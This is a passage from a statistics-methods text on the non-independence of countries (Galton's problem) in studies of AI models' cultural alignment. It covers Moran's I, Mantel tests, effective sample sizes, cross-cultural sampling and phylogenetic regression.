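To get a p-value, researchers shuffle the scores among the countries many times and count how often Moran's I is at least as high as the observed value. Six scores can be split into two blocs of three in only ten ways, and the observed split has the highest I. The p-value is therefore 0.10, the lowest possible for these six countries, so no result from them could be significant at the 5% level. A non-significant Moran's I in a small study is therefore poor evidence that its countries are independent.

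The size of I also depends heavily on the matrix. If countries in different blocs had a proximity of 0.5 rather than 0, the same scores would give I = 0.08. The p-value would still be 0.10, because every shuffled value would shrink in the same way. If all pairs were equally close, I would be exactly −0.20 whatever the scores. So values of I from different matrices are not comparable. A matrix in which most countries are moderately close, as with logged distances, gives small values even when the clustering is strong.

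Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, applied Moran's *I* to opinions about AI rather than to the values of AI models. They studied 348 organizations and citizens who both filled in a questionnaire and submitted a text to the European Commission's consultation on its planned AI law in 2020 and 2021. A language model, Qwen3.5, rated how much concern each text expressed about safety, rights and explainability. The researchers subtracted each respondent's questionnaire score from the text score and averaged the gaps by country. Across 23 countries, counting those that share a land border as neighbours, Moran's *I* was 0.347 (p = 0.036), against an expected −0.045.

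The evidence for clustering in that gap is weak. The p-value rises to 0.054 or 0.108 after correcting for three tested variables, depending on the correction method, and to 0.060 when only countries with at least five respondents are included. The scores for the texts clustered more clearly (I = 0.446, p = 0.009), while the questionnaire answers did not cluster significantly (I = 0.096, p = 0.24). The questionnaire result doesn't show that opinions about AI are independent across borders, because many national averages come from a handful of respondents and noise in the averages pulls I towards its expected value. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina also left the United Kingdom and Ireland out of the test as islands without neighbours, although the two countries share a land border.

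### Testing residuals as well as raw scores

Researchers should calculate Moran's I for both the predictor and the residuals, because a regression gives falsely precise estimates only when both are clustered. A high I for the raw outcome may be harmless if the predictors account for the clustering, and a low I can occur despite a problem if two clustered influences cancel out.

In the consultation data, business associations expressed much more concern in their texts than in their questionnaires (a gap of +1.00), while public authorities expressed less in their texts (−0.70). Neighbouring countries might have similar averages because similar kinds of organization responded there. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina tested the raw averages. Repeating the test after adjusting for type of organization would show whether geography helps explain the remaining similarity.

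Residuals can also show no clustering even when the countries in a bloc share an unmeasured influence. Suppose a researcher explains the six alignment scores above with a predictor that is 1 for every country in the first bloc and 0 for every country in the second, such as being WEIRD. The regression predicts 7 and 3, the residuals are −1, 0 and 1 in each bloc, and their Moran's I is −0.50, which suggests that the clustering has gone. But the regression line always passes through the two bloc averages, so it absorbs any accident of history that one bloc shares, and the residuals cannot show it. Spatial statistics software has a version of the test that adjusts for fitting the line, but the researcher still has only two cases, one for each bloc.

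### The dispute over Mantel tests

Instead of Moran's I, some researchers use the Mantel test, which compares two tables of distances by shuffling country labels. Statisticians disagree about when this is valid. It is valid if the question is only whether one variable follows geography, because the null hypothesis is then that location makes no difference. Even then, the test is usually weaker than Moran's I because turning scores into distances discards information.

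The dispute is mainly about comparing two tables that both follow geography or descent, such as countries' distances in a survey and in a language model. Suppose there are two blocs of six countries and two unrelated traits, each uniform within a bloc but different between blocs. The two tables of distances match perfectly, as they would for any two traits with this pattern. A random shuffle of the countries reproduces the match only once in 462 tries on average, so the Mantel test gives p ≈ 0.002, although there are effectively only two independent cases.

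A partial Mantel test is meant to solve this by holding a third table, such as geographic distance, constant. It can still give too many false positives, because the shuffling still breaks up the blocs. Defenders reply that some hypotheses are about distances, for example that countries a model represents as similar also have similar values. That justifies correlating the tables, but the p-value must still come from a comparison that preserves shared descent.

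### How closely values follow language and distance

Moran's I shows whether a variable clusters, but its size is hard to interpret. Phylogenetic signal is easier to interpret because it is the share of variation between societies that their family tree, usually a language tree, accounts for. Claessens and colleagues estimated this share for several national variables, along with the share that geographic proximity accounts for, in a single model so that each estimate adjusts for the other. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, to judge whether each share differed from zero.

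| Value | Countries | Share following language | Share following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional vs. secular | 116 | About 50%; strong evidence that it is above zero | Strong evidence that it is above zero |
| Survival vs. self-expression | 116 | About 80%; strong evidence that it is above zero | About 20%; evidence unclear |
| Tightness (strict norms, little tolerance of deviance) | 57 | Strong evidence that it is above zero | Strong evidence that it is zero |
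| Individualism | 67 | Strong evidence that it is above zero | Evidence unclear |

The first two rows are the axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, on which many AI studies measure alignment. GDP per capita, the usual predictor, also follows both language and distance, so a study that correlates alignment with GDP is likely to have clustering in both variables. The signals in those two rows are for human values, though, and alignment scores need their own estimate. A model's errors could weaken the signal by adding noise specific to each country, or strengthen it if the model does badly in a whole language.

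The shares also give an expected correlation between two countries, which is the sum of each share multiplied by the corresponding proximity. For survival values, two countries with a linguistic proximity of 0.75 and a geographic proximity of 0.5 have an expected correlation of about 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7.

### From correlation to effective number

For an average, the effective number of countries follows directly from the variance. When n countries fall into groups of equal size m, with a correlation of ρ within groups and none between them, the average has a variance of σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/n, by the factor already used for the 71% of countries. An average of N independent countries has a variance of σ²/N, and the two are equal when

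N = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 64 countries in eight groups of eight and a within-group correlation of 0.7, the effective number of countries is 64/5.9, or about 11. If the countries in each group were identical, it would be 8, the number of groups.

A correlation between two variables x and y needs a different formula. It is essentially the average of a product, each country's standardized x times its standardized y. When x and y are unrelated, the products for two countries in the same group have a correlation of ρₓρᵧ, so the correlation coefficient has a variance of about (1 + (m − 1)ρₓρᵧ)/n. With N independent countries, it would be 1/(N − 1). Equating the two gives

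N ≈ 1 + n / (1 + (m − 1)ρₓρᵧ)

For the same 64 countries, with both correlations at 0.7, N is 1 + 64/4.43, or about 15.

An example from New Guinea shows why both variables have to cluster. Bromham and Yaxley describe a negative correlation between the numbers of threatened languages and threatened mammals there. Languages are most endangered in the lowlands, possibly because of colonization or malaria, while mammals are most endangered in the highlands, possibly because of hunting. Each new location in either zone repeats this contrast, so it adds little evidence of a link. The correlation was no longer significant once researchers accounted for proximity. If threatened mammals had been scattered at random, each location would have been a nearly independent test, even if threatened languages were strongly clustered.

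Using the effective number of countries can change whether a correlation is statistically significant. Suppose a study of these 64 countries finds a correlation of 0.40 between alignment and national income. Treating the countries as independent gives p ≈ 0.001 and a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.59. With an effective number of about 15, p is about 0.13 and the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.75. The p-value comes from the usual t-test, t = r√(N − 2)/√(1 − r²), where N is the effective number instead of the actual number of countries. For the interval, researchers convert r to Fisher's scale (the inverse hyperbolic tangent), calculate the limits using a standard error of 1/√(N − 3), and convert them back.

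The next table repeats the calculation for other strengths of clustering, again with 64 countries in eight equal groups.

| Correlation within groups, both variables | Effective number for an average | Effective number for a correlation | p-value of r = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 65 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 40 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 24 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 15 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11 | 0.23 |

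The 65 in the first row is a harmless artifact of the approximation. If either variable is unclustered, clustering in the other does little to reduce the effective number of countries for the correlation. With ρₓ at 0.1 and ρᵧ at 0.7, the effective number is still about 44, and an r of 0.40 has a p-value of about 0.007. For the average of y over the same countries, the effective number is only 11. A dataset therefore has no single effective number, and a study that tests income, internet use and individualism should calculate one for each.

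### Estimating the correlation within groups

Researchers can take the correlation from the matrices, as in the example of survival values, or estimate it from the data by comparing the variance between groups with the variance within them. For the six alignment scores used above, the second method gives a correlation of 0.88. The effective number of countries for their average is then about 2.2, close to the number of blocs.

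Such estimates are imprecise when there are few groups. An estimate of 0.7 from eight groups of eight has a 95% interval from about 0.46 to 0.91. If both variables had the lower value, the effective number for the correlation would be 27 and an r of 0.40 would be significant. If both had the higher value, the effective number would be 10 and the same r would not be significant. A study should report this range, especially when its conclusion differs between the two ends. The calculation also gives a slightly low effective number when the relationship is real, because some of the clustering in y then comes from x and the residuals cluster less than y itself.

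An effective number corrects the p-value and the interval but leaves the correlation at 0.40, which may also be wrong. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) distinguishes dependence that only distorts precision from confounding, as in the example of British settlement. Its simulations show that controlling for dependence by default can remove bias or improve precision, but can also have no effect, reduce precision or introduce bias. A researcher cannot predict which of these will happen from Moran's I or the effective number, because it depends on what caused the clustering.

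Both formulas also assume groups of equal size, which real samples rarely have. For an average, m can be replaced by the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n. If one group had 36 of the 64 countries and seven others had four each, this value would be 22 instead of 8, and the effective number for an average would fall from 11 to about 4. Weighting groups equally, instead of countries, would raise it to about 10. For a correlation, the effective number falls less, from about 15 to 11 in a fuller calculation, because a correlation uses only differences from the overall average. The boundaries between real groups are also gradual, as between the Romance-speaking countries and the rest of Europe. Tree-based regression doesn't need boundaries because it uses the proximity of every pair of countries.

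## Choosing the cultural units and the sample

Estimating the effective number of countries corrects the p-value but leaves the sample as it is. The oldest remedy for Galton's problem changes the sample, by comparing fewer societies that share less history. Anthropologists built a research programme around this idea in the 1960s. An AI evaluator with the budget for ten or twenty countries also has to choose which ones to compare.

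### Naroll's sifting test

In *Two Solutions to Galton's Problem*, Naroll (1961) tested the link between social stratification and political complexity in societies along two overland routes by which customs could have spread. He measured the distance from each society to the next one of the same type. Most distances were either short, within a patch of similar neighbours, or long, between patches. He dropped repetitions of a type that were closer together than the typical long distance, so that each patch would count roughly once.

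His second test kept every society. It found that "hits", where the two traits matched as predicted, clustered more than "misses", where they did not. This could be because matching traits spread or survive more easily than mismatched ones, which would point to a real connection. But a single successful people that happened to have both traits could produce the same pattern.

### From 1,250 peoples to 186

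Murdock and White (1969), in *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, selected societies from a list of more than 1,250 worldwide. They first grouped neighbouring societies whose cultures were so alike that no world sample should include two of them. They then combined these clusters into 200 "sampling provinces", within which history probably still explained some of the resemblance, and took one society from each, usually the best described. Fourteen provinces turned out to be too similar to another one, and two (ancient Egypt and Tasmania) lacked records from a definite place and date. Removing these 16 and splitting two others in half left 186 societies, which include the Mbuti of central Africa, the Romans of about AD 110 and the Russians of 1955.

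Each society in the sample stands for one community at one date, because traits recorded in different villages or centuries may never have existed together. AI value studies often break this rule. For example, researchers compare the answers of current models with Hofstede's original scores, which come from surveys of IBM employees around 1970.

Murdock and White also left out eight colonizing peoples, including the English, French and Spaniards, because their cultures had influenced so many others. An AI study can hardly leave them out, since models tend to fit western Europe and the English-speaking countries best. But any sample that contains both Spain and Mexico still has the problem Murdock and White were avoiding, because Spanish culture influenced Mexico's.

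The sample's main achievement was to give researchers a common list of societies. Previously, most of them had chosen their own, with so little overlap that they could rarely test one scholar's variable against another's. By 2001 the shared database had nearly 2,000 variables. AI value studies have no such list. Those described so far cover 10, 13, 59, 92 or 107 countries, so when two of them disagree, it may be because they cover different countries.

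### The dependence that remained

The 186 societies are less closely related than those in earlier samples, but they are not independent. Only 85 are the sole representative of their language family or subfamily; thirteen, for example, speak Bantoid languages. *Parasites and politics* points out that societies in such a sample will still resemble their closer relatives more than their distant ones.

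Murdock and White measured how much neighbouring societies in their sample resembled each other. They arranged the societies in a line, with each one between its closest neighbours in geography and culture, and scored pairs on language, economy, political organization and rules of descent. A pair could score from 0 (alike on everything) to 8 (different on everything). Random pairs would average 5.80, and adjacent pairs in the sample averaged 4.18. In an older collection of 220 societies, the Human Relations Area Files, adjacent pairs averaged 3.28. Careful selection therefore removed only about a third of the resemblance between neighbours beyond that expected of random pairs.

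Murdock and White then compared societies farther apart on the line. Resemblance first fell to the chance level at three places apart for political organization, four for economy, nine for language and ten for descent. They concluded that a sample free of all these influences could have no more than about 20 societies, which they considered too few for reliable correlations. The figure is rough, because they checked the longer intervals on only 10 to 20% of the sample.

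In their own example, agriculture had a correlation of 0.457 with political organization above the level of the community. The p-value would be below one in a billion with 186 independent societies, but about 0.04 with 20. In a footnote added in 2002, White reported that the correlation averaged 0.527 in subsamples of widely spaced societies. Including related societies had therefore made this relationship look weaker while exaggerating the evidence for it.

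Eff (2001), in *Does Mr. Galton Still Have a Problem?*, used Moran's I to test 1,700 variables from the database. With his 10% threshold, about 170 should have shown autocorrelation by chance. He found it by distance in 44% of the variables and by language in 43%. Many of the variables overlap, so these percentages are only a guide, and they vary greatly by topic:

| Topic | Variables | Clustered by distance | Clustered by language |
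|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence economy | 22 | 91% | 95% |
| Adolescent initiation ceremonies | 32 | 100% | 97% |
| Child training | 144 | 35% | 39% |
| Divorce | 43 | 12% | 40% |
| Kin avoidance | 29 | 7% | 10% |

Kin avoidance, one of the customs in Tylor's table, clusters no more than expected by chance, at least in this sample. Eff also regressed women's contribution to subsistence on ten other variables. The residuals clustered by language (p = 0.01) and, less clearly, by distance (p = 0.065), so the ordinary standard errors were unreliable even with the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample.

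### What discarding countries costs

Thinning a sample also throws away information, because related countries are only partly duplicates. In the earlier example of 64 countries in eight groups of eight, with a within-group correlation of 0.7 on both variables, the effective number of countries for a correlation was about 15. Keeping one country from each group would reduce it to 8 at best. If the within-group correlation were only 0.3, thinning would reduce the effective number from 40 to 8. With eight countries, a correlation has to reach 0.71 to be significant, compared with about 0.51 with 15.

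Thinning makes more sense when each additional case takes a lot of work, as coding ethnographies does. White (1990) argued in *Sampling and Samples* that a random sample wastes much of this work, because it picks many similar societies from regions such as Bantu-speaking Africa. Choosing one society per distinctive culture gives a larger effective sample for the same effort. But a single case from each province gives no estimate of how much societies vary within it.

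Carol and Melvin Ember defended random sampling as a solution in its own right, arguing in 1998 that cases are independent if choosing one does not influence the choice of another. An encyclopedia entry also titled *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample* calls this "fundamentally mistaken". Like a census of countries, a random sample is good enough for describing known societies but not for claims about causes, because the societies in it can still be Galton's duplicate copies.

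### The same debate about languages

Linguists who look for universal features of language have tried much the same remedies. Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022) trace four decades of attempts to build an independent sample in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*. In the 1980s Revere Perkins chose 50 languages, with no more than one from any language family or cultural area. Matthew Dryer objected that three of them, Ingassana, Maasai and Songhai, might belong to a single family. Two languages can look unrelated because nobody has studied them enough to find the connection.

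Dryer instead divided the world into five large areas and accepted a pattern only if it appeared in all five. If the areas are independent and there is no real tendency, all five will go in the predicted direction about 3% of the time (1 in 32). Four or more will do so 19% of the time, and Dryer called a result in four areas only a "trend". An AI evaluator can use this check without discarding any countries, by testing whether models fit richer countries better within each part of the world. But Dryer conceded that some features may have spread so far that the whole world is effectively one area.

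Other linguists select languages that differ enough in their features, on the theory that related languages tend to be similar. Selecting countries this way would be risky in a study of AI values. Picking countries because they lie far apart on the Inglehart–Welzel map means selecting partly on the outcome, so the sample would exaggerate how much alignment varies around the world.

Macklin-Cordes and Round conclude that no sample of languages is both fully independent and large enough for statistics. They recommend keeping all the data and changing the statistical method, as biologists have done since the 1980s.

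### Flower's problem

Both remedies require researchers to decide what counts as one case. At the meeting where Galton objected to Tylor's paper, the anatomist William Flower also objected, saying that the method depended on the "units of comparison being of equivalent value". The anthropologists Andrey Korotayev and Victor de Munck later named this Flower's problem.

The World Values Survey counts China and Andorra as one case each, although China has more than ten thousand times as many people. It also has separate entries for Hong Kong and Macao, Great Britain and Northern Ireland, and the United States and Puerto Rico. Each decision is defensible, but together they affect any average over countries.

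Splitting a country into smaller units doesn't necessarily provide more evidence. According to the encyclopedia entry, if communities have a trait because the larger society around them has it, the effective number of cases is the number of larger societies. An evaluator who replaced Germany with its sixteen states would have sixteen rows of data, but the states share a constitution, a language and most of their media. By the same logic, the Nordic countries may be a single case for some questions.

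De Munck and Korotayev (2000), in *Cultural units in cross-cultural research*, argue that no statistical procedure solves the problem mechanically and that each research question needs its own solution. In studies of AI values, the choice of unit depends largely on the proposed cause. If a model matches Mexican values well because it learned from a lot of Spanish text, the natural unit is the language. If the proposed cause is censorship, the unit is the state that imposes it.

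### Is a country one culture?

The usual objection to using nations as units is that people within a country disagree too much to share a culture. Wightman and colleagues summarize psychologists' long dispute over this. Fischer and Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them. Akaliyski and colleagues reply that people's values cluster more by nation than by demographic group or world religion.

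In August 2026 Wightman and colleagues extended this dispute to AI models. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 respondents in 30 countries. They gave each respondent an alignment score for each model, based on how close the respondent's answers were to the model's on the response scale. Country alone predicted 7.3% of the variation in these scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models.

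Most of the variation lies within countries, as Fischer and Schwartz would expect. But fifteen characteristics of the respondents, including education, income, occupation and religion, explained no more of it than country did. Differences in the makeup of national populations didn't account for the national differences either. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give the countries similar populations, the spread between national averages hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of those averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

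The choice of questions made a bigger difference. On 21 questions about abstract personal values, based on Schwartz's theory, country explained much less for most of the models. The full set also included questions about gay rights, climate change and trust in institutions, where national politics and media may matter more. The choice of questionnaire can therefore make countries look like strong or weak units in a study of AI "values".

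Country can matter to the standard error even when it accounts for a modest share of the variation. If that share is 7.3 to 27.8%, the formula used earlier for countries in groups implies that an average over all 30 countries, based on 50,116 respondents, is only as precise as one based on about 110 to 410 independent people. Even this estimate treats the countries as unrelated, although the models fitted Scandinavia and central Europe best and some Balkan and Baltic countries worst. Wightman and colleagues didn't test how much of the country effect is regional.

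### Five "single-culture" countries and five "multi-culture" ones

Researchers can test whether a country has one culture rather than assume it. Anthropologists developed cultural consensus theory in the 1980s to find out whether people share a set of answers when there is no answer key to check them against. Researchers correlate each respondent's answers with everyone else's. If a single factor explains most of the agreement, the group has a consensus, and its strength is the share of variation that the factor explains.

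*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied the theory to ten countries from the World Values Survey. It divided them in advance using an index of ethnic diversity, the chance that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups. Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands were classed as "single-culture", and Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States as "multi-culture". Ten models each answered as people from each country under six prompts, giving 60 artificial respondents per country to compare with the real ones.

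Pothugunta and Lalor compared the two groups of countries on twelve topics. The groups did not differ significantly on any topic in whether the models' consensus answers matched the human ones. They differed significantly in the strength of consensus on one topic, happiness and well-being (p = 0.003, or 0.036 after correction for twelve tests). On that topic, the main factor explained much more of the variation among people than among models in the single-culture countries, a gap of 0.305. In the multi-culture countries, the gap was 0.031.

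That result comes from comparing five countries with five others, and three of the multi-culture countries are Spanish-speaking and Latin American. If those three counted as one case, and the averages and spread stayed the same, the p-value would rise to about 0.01, above the threshold of about 0.004 for a single result among twelve. Wealth may also have produced some of the consensus that the study attributes to having a single culture. The survey questions ask how often a family has gone without food, medicine, cash or shelter, or felt unsafe at home, and most people in Japan, Germany and the Netherlands can answer "never".

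The method would be more useful for choosing the cultural units. If Peruvians' answers showed two strong factors, treating Peru as one culture would hide a division. There would be little reason to treat Peru and Colombia as separate cases on a topic if people from both countries fitted a single factor with the same answers.

### Choosing ten or twenty countries

Suppose an evaluator can afford to test models on ten countries from the World Values Survey. One possible list has two blocs:

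- Australia, Canada, Great Britain, New Zealand and the United States
- Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru

It is cheap because it needs only two languages. Another list takes one country from each of ten areas: China, Egypt, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Peru, Russia, Turkey and Zimbabwe. The figures below assume a correlation of 0.7 between countries in the same bloc on both variables, and none between blocs or areas.

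| | Two blocs of five | Ten areas |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number for an average | 2.6 | 10 |
| Correlation across all ten needed for significance | Above 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Correlation within blocs needed for significance | 0.67 | Cannot be tested |
| Estimate of resemblance within blocs | Possible but very rough | Impossible |

The two-bloc list is nearly useless for supporting a claim about the world. Adding ten more countries from the same blocs would raise the effective number of independent countries for an average only from 2.6 to 2.7. The second list is much better for that purpose, but ten is an upper limit on its effective number, because German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish are all Indo-European languages and China has influenced Japan for well over a thousand years.

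But the two-bloc list is better for separating wealth from language. The evaluator can subtract each bloc's average and test whether models fit richer countries better than poorer ones that share their language, such as Chile better than Peru. The prompts need to name the country, or the model's answers will be identical throughout a bloc. The English-speaking bloc will contribute little, because all five of its countries are rich. In the list of ten areas, nearly every difference in wealth is also a difference in language, religion and history, and ten countries are too few to separate them.

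With twenty countries, the evaluator can get some of the advantages of both by adding a relative or neighbour for each of the ten areas: Taiwan for China, Jordan for Egypt, the Netherlands for Germany, Bangladesh for India, Malaysia for Indonesia, South Korea for Japan, Colombia for Peru, Ukraine for Russia, Kazakhstan for Turkey and Kenya for Zimbabwe. Kazakhstan's place is debatable because its language is related to Turkish but it shares a Soviet past with Russia. On the same assumptions, the effective number for an average is about 12, and a correlation must reach about 0.54 to be significant. The second country in each pair adds little precision, but it lets the evaluator estimate how similar related countries are. With ten pairs, an estimate of 0.7 would have a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.9.

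The pairs also let the evaluator check whether the result depends on which country represents each area. Taking one country from each pair gives 1,024 possible samples of ten, and the evaluator can report how the correlation varies among them. These samples overlap, so they don't count as 1,024 replications. But if the correlation disappears whenever the Netherlands replaces Germany, it depends on the choice of one country and is not evidence of a pattern across the ten areas.

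Murdock and White usually picked the best-described society in each province. AI evaluators should not follow this rule, because a well-documented country probably has more text in the training data. A sample of such countries would make models look better than they are. It is safer to draw the country at random from those in the area with usable survey data, before anyone has seen the models' answers.

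## Correcting for shared descent

The biologists' approach of keeping every case and correcting for its ancestry reached anthropology in the 1990s. In *The Comparative Method in Anthropology*, Mace and Pagel (1994) proposed counting how often two traits changed together, rather than how many societies have both today.

Mace's *Introduction to Part II* reuses an earlier example of nine related cultures. Five have traits A and B, and the other four have changed versions of both. Fisher's exact test, which treats the nine as independent, gives a p-value of 0.008. But the two traits may have changed together only once, in a common ancestor of the four, or once in each of the four. Four joint changes would be good evidence that one trait affects the other, but a single one could easily be a coincidence. The nine cultures look the same today either way, so researchers need a family tree to tell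 the two histories apart.

### Independent contrasts

In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) developed the first widely used method, independent contrasts, for comparing species. Sweden's and Norway's values both reflect a long shared history, but the difference between them arose after the two societies separated, independently of the difference between Egypt's and Jordan's values. Felsenstein therefore analyses such differences, or contrasts, instead of the values themselves.

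Take four societies with two traits, x and y. A has the values (1, 2), B has (2, 1), C has (8, 9) and D has (9, 8). A and B are sisters, and so are C and D. The tree has a depth of 1, and sisters share the first 0.8 of their history. The plain correlation between x and y is 0.96 (p = 0.04). The corrected one takes five steps:

1. Subtract one sister from the other. A − B is −1 on x and +1 on y, and so is C − D.
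2. Divide each difference by its standard deviation. If traits drift at random, the variance of a difference is the total length of the branches that separate the two societies, here 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.
3. Replace each pair with an estimate of its common ancestor. With equal branches this is the average, (1.5, 1.5) for A and B and (8.5, 8.5) for C and D. With unequal branches, the society on the shorter one gets more weight.
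4. Lengthen the branch leading to each ancestor, because its values are only an estimate. The extra length is 0.2 × 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.1, so the branch grows from 0.8 to 0.9.
5. Compare the two ancestors in the same way. They differ by 7 on both traits, with a variance of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

| Contrast | Difference in x | Difference in y | Variance | Standardized x | Standardized y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
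| A − B | −1 | 1 | 0.4 | −1.58 | 1.58 |
| C − D | −1 | 1 | 0.4 | −1.58 | 1.58 |
| Ancestor of C and D − ancestor of A and B | 7 | 7 | 1.8 | 5.22 | 5.22 |

It is arbitrary whether one subtracts A from B or B from A, so the correlation uses distances from zero rather than from the mean:

r = (5.22² − 1.58² − 1.58²) / (5.22² + 1.58² + 1.58²) = 22.2/32.2 = 0.69

The p-value is now about 0.31. The original 0.96 came almost entirely from the gap between the two pairs, which is a single split. Within both pairs, the society with the higher x has the lower y. Three contrasts are too few to show much, so this doesn't mean that x and y are unrelated.

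Felsenstein also gives a larger example, in which 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. The two traits evolved independently, but an ordinary regression finds a significant slope. The 40 species provide closer to 3 independent data points than 40. A rank correlation is nearly as misleading (p just under 0.065), so AI researchers can't avoid the problem by ranking countries.

### Phylogenetic least squares

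A study of alignment may have several predictors, and for that researchers use phylogenetic least squares, a regression that makes the same correction. It estimates the coefficients as

β = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹y

Here y lists the outcomes, such as each country's alignment score, and X has a column of ones for the intercept and a column for each predictor. V contains the covariances that shared descent would produce among the residuals. If the countries were independent, V would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula would give the same estimates as ordinary regression.

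Each entry of V is the length of history that two societies share, from the root of the tree to their last common ancestor. For the four societies it is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

V⁻¹ gives less weight to what close relatives have in common and more to the differences between them. With this weighting, the slope is 0.69 (95% interval −1.5 to 2.9), compared with 0.96 (0.1 to 1.8) in ordinary regression. Macklin-Cordes and Round explain that contrasts are a special case of this regression, for trees that always split in two and traits that drift at random.

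Random drift means that a trait is as likely to go up as down at every step, whatever it did before and whatever it does on other branches. The variance of the accumulated change then grows in proportion to time, and the covariance of two societies is the variance that built up before they separated. Felsenstein saw many reasons to doubt this assumption even for species. Selection can push a trait in one direction for a long time, and the same weather or predators can push separate lineages the same way. The assumption has similar problems for values. Rising incomes may make many countries more secular at once, and unlimited drift would eventually carry a value past the end of a survey scale. Jäger (2026) handles the second problem in *Computational Typology* with a model in which a trait drifts but tends to return to a long-run average.

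In a regression, the drift assumption applies only to the residuals, the part of the alignment scores that the predictors leave unexplained. The method requires these residuals to be more similar in more closely related countries. It doesn't require the scores themselves to be inherited, and they aren't.

The biologist Mark Pagel's λ (lambda) lets the strength of this resemblance vary. It multiplies every entry of V outside the diagonal by a number from 0 to 1, so it is a measure of phylogenetic signal. At 1 the tree matters fully, and at 0 the societies are independent. For the four societies:

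| λ | Covariance of sisters | Correlation of x and y | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Researchers usually estimate λ from the data, so that the correction is weak when related societies don't resemble each other. This works badly with few societies. Estimating λ for a regression of y on x by maximum likelihood gives 0 here, which brings back the correlation of 0.96. Restricted maximum likelihood, a common variant, gives 1. Both values fit the data about equally well, partly because the regression line passes between the pairs and accounts for most of the difference between them. Macklin-Cordes and Round report that λ is somewhat unreliable with fewer than 20 societies, and some AI studies have only ten or thirteen countries. Such studies should report their results for several values of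 λ, as in the table.

### What an intercept per language family misses

A simpler correction is to give each language family its own intercept, so that all its members can score higher or lower than the predictors suggest. This could work as well as the tree for the four societies, which have only one level of relatedness, but real families have many. Jäger points out that family intercepts treat Spanish as equally close to Portuguese and to Greek, because all three are Indo-European. They also assume as much resemblance within Afro-Asiatic, which began to split more than 10,000 years ago, as within Mongolic, which split 700 to 800 years ago.

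Suppose a family has eight countries in two branches of four. All eight share 0.4 of their history, and countries in the same branch share 0.8. The family intercept accounts for the 0.4 that all eight share. This leaves 0.6, of which countries in the same branch share 0.4, so their residuals have a correlation of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. In a study of many such families, with a predictor that follows the same tree, the true standard error would be about 1.6 times the reported one, and a nominal 5% test would have a false positive rate of about 23%.

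Jäger tested both corrections on an old claim that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. Across 1,182 languages, the uncorrected correlation was 0.39. With family intercepts, the correlation was 0.58 between families but −0.07 within them (95% interval −0.13 to −0.01). Taken at face value, the negative correlation means that related languages with more speakers tend to have fewer distinct sounds. When Jäger added a tree, the correlation within families shrank to −0.04 and its interval included zero.

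A tree can also reveal a relationship that family intercepts miss. Languages that put grammatical markers at the front of a word tend to have prepositions, like English "in", rather than postpositions, which follow the noun. With family intercepts, the interval for the correlation within families ran from −0.67 to 0.98. With the tree, the correlation was 0.35, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.62. The data favoured the model with the tree by more than a hundred billion to one in both comparisons.

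Jäger concludes that the lack of a correlation within language families "essentially excludes" a direct effect of speaker numbers on sounds. That seems too strong, because today's speaker numbers are a poor guide to the populations in which those sounds developed. But AI evaluators should still check for the same pattern. If models fit richer countries better only in comparisons between language families, something about those families other than wealth may be the reason.

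### From languages to nations

The tips of a language tree are languages, but a regression on countries needs proximities between countries. One option is to assign each country its most widely spoken language. The country in the earlier example, where 60% speak Dutch and 40% French, would then have a proximity of 1 to a Dutch-speaking country and 0.25 to a French-speaking one. Weighting the languages by their speakers gives 0.7 and 0.55, which is much more reasonable because it also counts the French speakers.

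The weighting also has a statistical justification. If the values of each language community drift along the tree, and a nation's value is the average over its communities, then the covariance between two nations is exactly their speaker-weighted proximity. Contrasts can't be computed for a nation with several languages, because it doesn't sit at a single tip, but least squares can use any valid table of covariances as V.

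Researchers still have to decide which speakers to count when they measure how closely countries are related by language. Counting only first-language speakers places Kenya close to Tanzania, among others. Including second-language speakers would also bring it closer to Britain, because many Kenyans speak English as a second language. First languages are the better guide to inherited values, but the language people write in may matter more if the hypothesis is about the text models are trained on.

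Nations that share a language, such as Mexico and Peru, cause a different problem. Researchers add a very small number to the diagonal in such cases, but V then allows hardly any difference between the two nations, which can produce absurd weights. If each country had its own branch of only 0.001, a one-point difference between Mexico and Peru would count as 22 standard deviations, whereas the seven-point gap between the two ancestors in the four-society example counted as only 5. The model therefore needs a realistic amount of country-specific variation, which a λ below 1 provides. With a λ of 0.8, two countries that speak only Spanish would have a correlation of 0.8.

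### Do cultures evolve as trees?

Societies often exchange traits, which separate species rarely do. *Comparative Methods for Studying Cultural Trait Evolution* (Nunn, Borgerhoff Mulder and Langley, 2006) lists three assumptions behind tree methods: societies are related as branches of a tree, traits pass from parent to daughter societies, and models of biological change suit cultural traits. Trade, teaching and conquest can violate all three.

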